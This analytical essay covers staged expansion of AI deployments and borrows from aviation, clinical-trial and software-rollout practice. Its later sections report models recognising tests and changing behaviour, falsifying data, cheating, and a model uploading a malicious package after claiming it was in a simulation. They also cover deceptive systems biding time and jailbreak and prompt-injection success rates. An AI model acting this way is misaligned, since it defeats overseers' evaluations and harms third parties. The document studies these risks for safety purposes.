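American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That figure follows from the rule of three, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to reach it. The same fleet would take about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

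A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, but the cars would be carrying the public before anyone knew whether they were safe enough to do so. One participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, gave the mileage figure when asking why the calculation used only 100 cars.

Strong prior evidence reduces the required driving distance, but the distance is still large. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target.

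The problem is worse for software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this limit runs about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

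Even when engineers extrapolate from the improvement as they fix bugs, showing that a program meets its target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

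Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A developer who multiplies a classifier's miss rate by a human reviewer's is also assuming that their misses are independent.

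Littlewood, a software reliability researcher, concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Regulators have dealt with this limit in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that a system's makers followed good practice, and do not ask for statistical proof that its software is reliable enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical tests, though usually for systems with less extreme reliability targets.

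For rare AI disasters, the case for expansion has to rest mainly on evidence other than a clean record. Tests may show that the system can't do the harm, or determined attackers may have failed to break its safeguards. Strict limits on its permissions can also keep any failure small.

Near misses can also help, because they are common enough to count. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, updates confidence separately for each kind of driving situation as evidence comes in. Such estimates can draw on near misses. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 turns into a disaster, and a system has had no near misses in 100,000 uses. The upper bound on the disaster rate is then 3 in 100 million uses. However, the one-in-1,000 figure needs its own evidence, and some disasters give no warning, since a criminal using a model to plan an attack, for example, will not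 report a near miss.

### Software ramps

Several industries already have rules for how fast to expand. LinkedIn, which was running over 5,000 experiments a year, developed one for new features on its website. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, explain that a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of users, and can skip levels if the evidence is good. The name stands for speed, quality and risk. The risk of moving to a given level is

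risk = size of the effect × share of users affected × percentage of traffic.

Suppose a feature lowers a measure of site health by 2% among the half of users it affects. The risk is 0.1% at 10% of traffic and 0.25% at 25%. If LinkedIn tolerates a risk of 0.2%, the feature can go to 10% but not to 25%. The formula also sets a minimum for the last two factors, so that a severe effect on a few people can still stop a feature.

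LinkedIn checks the results every day, which with an ordinary statistical test would give a bad feature many chances to pass by luck. It therefore uses a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. Each day the test recommends expanding, stopping or waiting, and if it is still inconclusive after seven days, it recommends expanding. Its settings allow up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping an acceptable one. LinkedIn accepts the 20% risk because it can spot bad features quickly.

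Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. The rule expanded 71% of them to half of traffic in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. At the 5% level, it approved 58% of experiments after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions. This shows that the rule is fast and consistent, but the replay compared its decisions with its own later ones, not with a separate measure of harm.

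LinkedIn's experience also shows that a larger, shorter stage can be safer than a smaller, longer one. A change that cuts revenue by 1% might go undetected through two weeks at 10% of users, but two days at 50% would reveal it. The two-day trial also does less damage, because it is equivalent to exposing the whole site for one day instead of 1.4.

### Dose escalation

Doctors who give a new cancer drug to people for the first time start with a dose they expect to be safe, based on animal tests or experience with other diseases. They then raise it to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The usual method is the 3+3 design, which *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes. Three patients receive a dose, and the next step depends on how many have a severe side effect:

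- If none do, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of them has a severe side effect.
- If two or more do, out of three or six, the trial stops and the doctors choose the dose below.

This is very little evidence. If three patients have no severe side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. A dose that seriously harms half of patients has a 17% chance of passing. Doctors accept this partly because few patients are at risk at a time, and partly because a dose that is too low may do nothing for people who are very ill. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* notes that trials often aim for a dose at which 30% of patients have a severe side effect. Risks this high would be indefensible for an AI system whose users are healthy and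 have other options.

The 3+3 design also uses only the results from the current dose, and doctors using it never state what rate of severe side effects they would accept. Its main successor, the continual reassessment method, fixes both problems. Doctors choose a target rate, and a statistical model uses the results from all doses to estimate which one comes closest to it. Like SafeOpt, the method uses evidence from one point to draw conclusions about others, and those conclusions can be wrong if the model is wrong.

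Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with only three dose levels. The 3+3 design found the right dose in 46% of trials on average. The continual reassessment method found it in 36% to 49%, depending on its prior and the number of patients in each group. With so few dose levels, the model had little chance to use its extra information. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless considers model-based designs more likely to find the right dose, according to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*. Practice is changing slowly. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that the 3+3 design's share had fallen from 88% to 74%.

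Modern targeted drugs can cause side effects later in treatment than older chemotherapy does, so some researchers want to watch patients beyond the first treatment cycle before deciding on the next dose. AI developers have the same reason to wait longer before expanding a deployment when harms are slow to appear.

### Twin-engine aircraft

For decades, US rules kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit to 75 minutes in 1977, 120 in 1985 and 180 in 1988. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), an airline normally needed 12 months' experience with an aircraft before flying it under the 120-minute limit, and another 12 months at that limit before moving to 180.

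The aircraft also has to qualify. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness standards, the usual route requires at least 250,000 hours of engine use worldwide and a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The last column of the table below shows what each rate implies if the two engines fail independently.

| Time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops during the longest diversion |
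|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (300, for example) | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |

The permitted engine shutdown rate falls faster than the flying time rises, so the risk per diversion falls with each step further from an airport. The FAA also counts shutdowns rather than crashes, because shutdowns are much more common. At the rate required for flying up to 180 minutes from an airport, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns.

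The FAA also guards against dangers other than engine failure by requiring that fire suppression in the cargo hold last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines need special procedures for maintaining both engines, since the same mistake on each could make them fail together.

Approval depends on continued good results. A regulation reproduced in training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, requires the world fleet to stay at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the 180-minute limit, and 0.01 beyond it. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers for corrections and can withdraw approval. Between 1985 and 2004, these flights grew from under 1,000 a month to over 1,000 a day, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half. The rule doesn't account for all of this, since better engines made the growth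 possible, but it did tie expansion to a measured improvement.

Manufacturers can also replace most of the service record with other evidence if they show that the new design avoids the faults of their earlier aircraft and put it through demanding tests. Boeing's 777 was the first to take this route. A route that combines such evidence with some service experience needs 15,000 engine-hours instead of 250,000. The FAA in effect accepts a stronger prior in exchange for a shorter record, which is reasonable because engineers understand how engines fail, but AI developers don't yet understand their models that well.

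These industries differ most in what they do when the evidence is unclear. LinkedIn expands, a cancer trial treats three more patients at the same dose, and an airline stays within its current limit. An AI developer can follow LinkedIn if the worst outcome is an annoying feature, but should follow the airlines if people could get seriously hurt.

### A recipe for choosing the step size

A developer can combine these ideas into a calculation for each type of harm:

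1. **Set a harm budget.** Decide how many incidents would be acceptable during the next stage, before seeing the results of the current one.
2. **Count the usable evidence.** Leave out uses too recent for harm to have appeared, and multiply the rest by the fraction of incidents that people would notice.
3. **Bound the rate.** Divide 3 by the usable evidence if there were no incidents. Use 4.7 instead of 3 after one noticed incident, and 6.3 after two.
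4. **Multiply by planned exposure.** This gives a cautious estimate of the number of incidents in the next stage. Include the uses that will take place while the developer waits for the last results.
5. **Choose the step size.** Take the largest stage that keeps the estimate within the budget.

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions. It has checked 60,000 prescriptions with no known serious error, 10,000 of them in the past month. Errors can take a month to be discovered, so those 10,000 don't count yet. Staff catch 60% of planted mistakes, so the usable evidence is 50,000 × 0.6 = 30,000 prescriptions, and the bound is 1 serious error in 10,000.

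With a budget of five errors, the next stage can cover 50,000 prescriptions. If the hospital expects to check 20,000 a month, it should stop expanding and review the results after 30,000, because it will check another 20,000 in the month it takes to discover the last errors.

With a budget of three incidents per stage and perfect detection, each stage can be as large as all past use. Total use therefore doubles with each stage, and growing a hundredfold takes about seven stages with no detected incidents. With a budget of one incident, it takes about 16 stages. If the budget is three but people notice only a fifth of incidents, it takes about 25, so improving detection can speed up expansion considerably.

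The calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. A developer with good grounds for a high P could use the conservative Bayesian method instead of step 3, at least until the first incident. Once incidents occur regularly, the bound settles near the true rate and the stages stop growing. The developer then has to make the system safer or argue that the benefits of wider use justify a larger budget.

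For catastrophes, the acceptable expected number of incidents is far below one. If a developer will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster during the next stage, 10,000 uses without incident justify only about 0.003 of another use. The developer should not expand without other evidence that the disaster won't happen.

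## When evidence from one stage does not hold at the next

The method for choosing a step size works only if the next stage resembles the last one, much as SafeOpt works only if neighbouring options have similar safety scores. A deployment can break this condition without any recorded incidents, so the developer can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

### Different users

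Early users are rarely a random sample of later ones. A laboratory's first partners tend to be skilled, and they know whom to call when an answer looks odd. The public includes novices who will act on a wrong answer and some people who want to cause harm.

Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 in 10,000 uses by experts and 1 in 500 uses by novices. If experts account for 95% of uses in the pilot, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If novices account for 80% of uses after public release, the rate rises to about 16 in 10,000, even though the system has not changed.

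A pilot with no incidents can still miss a high incident rate in one group of users. After 10,000 uses without an incident, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate of 3 in 10,000. If only 500 of those uses came from novices, the bound for novices is 3 in 500, which is 20 times higher. A developer should calculate a separate bound for each kind of user and use the bound for the group that will grow most to set the size of the next stage. If the pilot left a group out, its data can't provide a bound for that group, so the developer has to admit some of those people first, perhaps a few hundred drawn at random from a waiting list.

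New users also write different instructions, which can greatly affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by attacking outside software projects. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using it, Astra went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. A pilot with engineers who spell out every limit could therefore miss problems that would appear when customers forget to state those limits.

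OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with the new model. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. The comparison between the models probably applies to outside customers better than the rate itself does, since riskier tasks would tend to raise both models' figures.

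Safeguards can change along with the users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are still one model, with stronger safeguards in the public version, Fable. A clean record among Mythos users is therefore weak evidence that Fable's safeguards will hold against the public, and Fable's record is weak evidence of what the public would do without those safeguards.

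A change in who uses a system usually shows first in the requests. If a tool piloted with hospital pharmacists starts to receive questions from worried parents, the error rate measured in the pilot no longer applies. The developer can track the share of requests unlike anything in the pilot, and stop expanding when that share passes a level set in advance.

### Users who search for weak points

An average failure rate does not limit what a determined person can achieve, because attackers look for weaknesses and reuse the ones they find.

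Repetition alone makes a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file to redirect an agent. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − 0.9979ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks will fail however often anyone repeats them, and a clever attacker learns from each failure.

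The security company Gray Swan ran a test closer to what attackers do. It used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but the rate is still too high to reassure a company whose agent reads thousands of hostile web pages.

OpenAI scores resistance to jailbreaks in a similar way. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A gate for wider release should use a measure like this, and the number of attempts should grow with the number of users, because more users will include more people who try to jailbreak the model. Some will be better at it than the developer's testers. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in the month of its release.

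Many blocked requests that differ only slightly from each other suggest that somebody is searching for a version that gets through, especially if they come from new accounts. The developer can respond by limiting attempts and closing accounts. Each time before expanding access, it can also pay outsiders to attack the system under the conditions that the next group of users will have.

### Limits on how far behaviour may change

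One proposed safeguard is to start from a policy known to be safe and limit how far any new version can depart from it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) describes this as an appealing and popular idea, and one that developers already apply when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

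KL = Σ new(x) · ln(new(x)/old(x)),

where old(x) and new(x) are the probabilities of output x under the two policies, and the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero if the policies are identical.

Critics in a forum discussion object that such a limit protects against harmful changes that arise by chance, but not against those an optimiser produces. The danger may lie in a small part of the model's behaviour, and that part can change enormously even when the overall change is modest.

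For example, suppose the safe policy chooses among a million equally likely outputs, one of which is dangerous, and the limit on KL divergence is 1.

- **A random change:** the new policy keeps a random 37% of the outputs, all equally likely, and drops the rest. This uses up the whole limit. At worst, the probability of the dangerous output rises from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million.
- **An optimised change:** the new policy moves as much probability as it can onto the dangerous output. Within the same limit, that output's probability rises to about 9.5%, or 95,000 in a million.

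The risk grows if the developer measures each version's divergence from the previous version. A second optimised step then raises the probability of the dangerous output to about 68%, and a third can make it certain. Measuring every version against the original policy prevents this, because certainty would need a divergence of 13.8, which is above the limit. Tightening the limit helps less than one might expect, because the optimiser can still raise the probability to about 1.2% at a tenth of the original limit.

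A separate cap on each output's probability would be much stronger. If no output could become more than 2.7 times as likely as before, the dangerous one would stay at or below 2.7 in a million whatever the optimiser did. But the model could hardly learn anything new, because learning a skill often means making rare outputs common.

The example assumes an optimiser that selects for the dangerous output. Training selects for reward, so the objection applies when harmful behaviour happens to earn reward. This is a realistic worry, given that OpenAI traced its agents' break-in at Hugging Face partly to training that had rewarded cheating. A gate should therefore not accept 99.9% agreement between the new and old versions as evidence of safety, and reviewers should read the 0.1% of requests on which the two versions differ.

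### Models that recognise tests

Most evidence for a gate comes from tests, and models have become good at recognising them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

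That experiment measures what models can do when asked, but models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues write that in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of some runs. They also write that Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

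Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

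Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence that it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how large the effect is or whether it makes behaviour better or worse.

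Two small pieces of evidence suggest that models can behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the more obvious tests may also have been easier.

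Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the consequences as unreal. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It later emerged that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a misconfigured test, in one of the incidents described earlier. Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, but withdrew that in a fuller assessment and described the reasoning as biased. When its researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

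Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%, although the two models had seemed comparable. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Because the exercise was indeed simulated, the results don't show what the newer models would do on real systems. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

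Because the effect can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct its test results by a fixed factor. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against relying on one overall rate of evaluation awareness, since models can think about a test in several ways that affect behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

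The best remedy so far is to test on real work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases. That is far less often than in Apollo's tests, but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. In cases where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so recognition that shows up in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

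But a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to whether it recognises a test. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A later model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them but leave that out of its reasoning. A developer can check for this more directly by adding and removing cues that a task is a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the test result does not carry over to real use.

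### Systems that wait for more power

A deceptive system might behave well until it has enough access for misbehavior to succeed. At low levels of access, its record would be identical to an honest system's. If a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its system is deceptive in this way, then by Bayes' rule the probability is still 5% after a million clean uses at that level.

On one reading, this defeats the purpose of staging. *AGI Ruin*, a widely discussed essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", though it does not claim that alignment would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The first stage at which a system could do irreversible damage is such a try, and the record from earlier stages contains no example of the system declining an opportunity to do so.

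The other reading is that raising the stakes gradually is still much safer than giving an untried system a critical job. Deception has to be nearly perfect to leave no trace. If a deceptive system slipped on average once in 10,000 uses and the developer noticed every slip, 30,000 clean uses would cut the probability of deception from 5% to about 0.3%. A slip at an early stage would also do less damage. One of the forum critics accepts this comparison but doubts that a gradual path will be available, because some increases in power may be sudden.

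These readings are compatible. Staging protects against a careless deceiver and limits the damage at each step, but a clean record is weak evidence that a system is not deceiving carefully. A gate therefore needs evidence that would differ between an honest system and a deceptive one, such as readings of the model's internal states or its response to planted temptations that it cannot tell from real ones. Without such evidence, the gate needs barriers that would hold even if the system were deceptive.

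### Harms that appear late or only at scale

In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, that its first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. For seven months, any decision that assumed no such incidents had occurred was based on a false record. A developer can reduce this risk by running its newest detectors over old logs before each gate. If the detectors keep finding old incidents, the developer has overestimated how many it notices.

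Other harms arise only when many systems run at once. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a hundredfold expansion can create about 11,000 times as many possible pairwise interactions. Even small teams can behave differently from a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

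In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

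The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's record, or from the same team's record on another task.

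Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients or try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file.

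Other experiments in the study had teams of eleven or twelve agents write consulting proposals. All the experiments used Claude models and fairly small teams, so they give reason for caution about larger deployments but don't measure how those would behave. Operators should test whole teams at the size they plan to run. They should also watch for a rise in incidents per agent as agents are added, and for problems that several agents noticed but none fixed.

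### Small steps that add up

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Clearance usually requires no clinical trial. A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for another, creating a chain of devices that were each cleared by comparison with the one before.

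One chain led to the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* back through 95 devices and more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

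A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe or effective, and recommended replacing the process. The committee did not suggest that devices on the market were generally unsafe. For a small change to a well-understood product, comparing the new version with the old one is a sensible way to avoid repeating old trials.

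Even if each device is similar to the one before it, small increases in risk can accumulate, as with marginal risk, until the last device is far less safe than the first. A device's failure also does not automatically remove from the market the later devices that qualified by comparison with it. AI developers could build similar chains under the European code's exemption for a "similarly safe or safer model", if the older model had itself qualified by comparison.

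A developer is at risk once nobody can name the last version that had direct evidence of safety. The developer can avoid this by comparing every version with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one, and by making a full safety case from scratch after a set number of steps. If a reference version later turns out to be unsafe, every approval that relied on it needs a new review.

### Questions for a gate review

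Reviewers can ask these questions before each expansion step to decide which evidence still counts.

| Question | Evidence that carries over | Evidence to gather afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Who will the new users be? | Error rates for groups that already use the system heavily | Error rates for groups that were absent or rare, and for the instructions they write |
| How hard will people attack it? | Tests showing that fixes for known attacks still work | Results against new attackers with a larger budget of attempts |
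| What changed in the model? | Results on tasks where both versions behave alike and the stakes are the same | A review of the cases where they differ, and tests of the safeguards on the new version |
| Can the model tell that it is in a test? | Results that stay the same when testers add or remove cues | Replays of real tasks, and monitoring of real use |
| What could it do with its new access? | Tests of barriers that will stay in place | Attempts to break any new barriers, and evidence that does not depend on past good behaviour |
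| How many agents will interact? | Each agent's skill at its own task | Tests of the whole team at its planned size |
| Could past harm still be undiscovered? | Uses old enough for harm to have appeared, checked with current detectors | Results from recent uses, once enough time has passed |
| When did the system last have direct evidence of its own? | Comparisons with a fixed reference that is still considered safe | A full safety case, if the chain of comparisons has passed its agreed length |

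## What waiting costs and what it buys

Gathering fresh evidence before each expansion takes time, and people who would have benefited go without the system in the meantime. Suppose that in every 2,000 prescriptions, the hospital's prescription-checking tool catches one dangerous drug interaction that staff would have missed. Withholding it from 20,000 prescriptions a month leaves ten patients unprotected each month. Nobody records those ten as incidents, so a developer that counts only its system's own errors will tend to wait too long.

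### The case for moving faster

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving them from real use. The argument is that no laboratory can anticipate everything people will do with a system, so some flaws appear only after release, and it is better to find them while models are weaker. On this view, waiting delays what developers learn from use as well as the system's benefits. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) applies this argument to hacking tools. The company expects the first vetted organisations to help it "learn from real-world use", and plans to widen access as it learns.

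Models that recognize tests are harder to evaluate. This strengthens the argument for iterative deployment, since real work is harder to mistake for a test. But iterative deployment works only if flaws first show up as small failures that the developer can correct.

Delay can also leave defenders without tools. OpenAI points out that many organisations have no round-the-clock security team, and it committed $10 million in credits to help spread its models' defensive abilities. But the programme, which was meant to reach defenders broadly, began mostly with large companies. The participants OpenAI named in April 2026 included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and NVIDIA.

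A developer that waits alone may give up the benefits of deployment without reducing the danger, because rivals may release similar abilities anyway. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), even without using Anthropic's Mythos models, researchers could already find many of the flaws those models were finding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

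### The case for moving slower

Delaying the wider release of a model that can find flaws in widely used software gives defenders time to patch them. Such a model helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have more to do. They must write a fix, test it and install it on millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix.

Developers can also use the time to build safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers, about two months after its limited release of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared safeguarded Claude models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai,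 and skilled attackers would use more sophisticated techniques. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that work on safeguards makes models harder to misuse.

Finally, a small release limits the damage from early failures. For example, Anthropic learned of a weak point in its supply chain from the leak of Mythos Preview, before thousands of companies had access to the model.

### When staging would be superfluous

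Stein-Perlman has argued that staged release adds little for a hosted model if its developer does everything else well. The developer would have to run tests that draw out any dangerous ability, leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something, build safeguards that withstand attack, and monitor both requests and the data customers use for retraining. He also noted that most releases at the time advanced the frontier only slightly, so they hardly needed staging.

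But he thought no company was doing all of this very well, which made staging more important. He tentatively proposed releasing frontier models at first without access to retraining or powerful agent software, or limiting that access to trusted users or to a group small enough to watch closely.

Stein-Perlman's conditions for skipping staged release did not hold in 2026. The jumps were large. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the April gains in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest the institute had observed. Risk assessment was poor, since Anthropic's audits gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Misuse prevention was better but imperfect, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. By his own reasoning, then, staged release was worthwhile.

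Limiting public access could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Even with excellent safeguards, defenders would still need trusted access to fix software before another company published an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's records can be used to check whether early access gives defenders a useful head start. On 7 April 2026 the company began giving vetted defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it later expanded. It also used its models to search open-source software, and it publishes the results on a dashboard with a ledger of individual findings (Anthropic, 2026).

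| Position on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without an independent check, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones.

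The security company VulnCheck is more critical of Glasswing's record. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had not been marked fixed.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws and VulnCheck counts 217. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's own list of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic suggests that 217 is too low. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

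Many of those reports were recent, which makes the percentage look worse than it is, so older reports give a fairer test. Openwall (2026) preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for those early reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch after 164 days. Some of the 60% will have been duplicates or mistakes, but repair was still slow.

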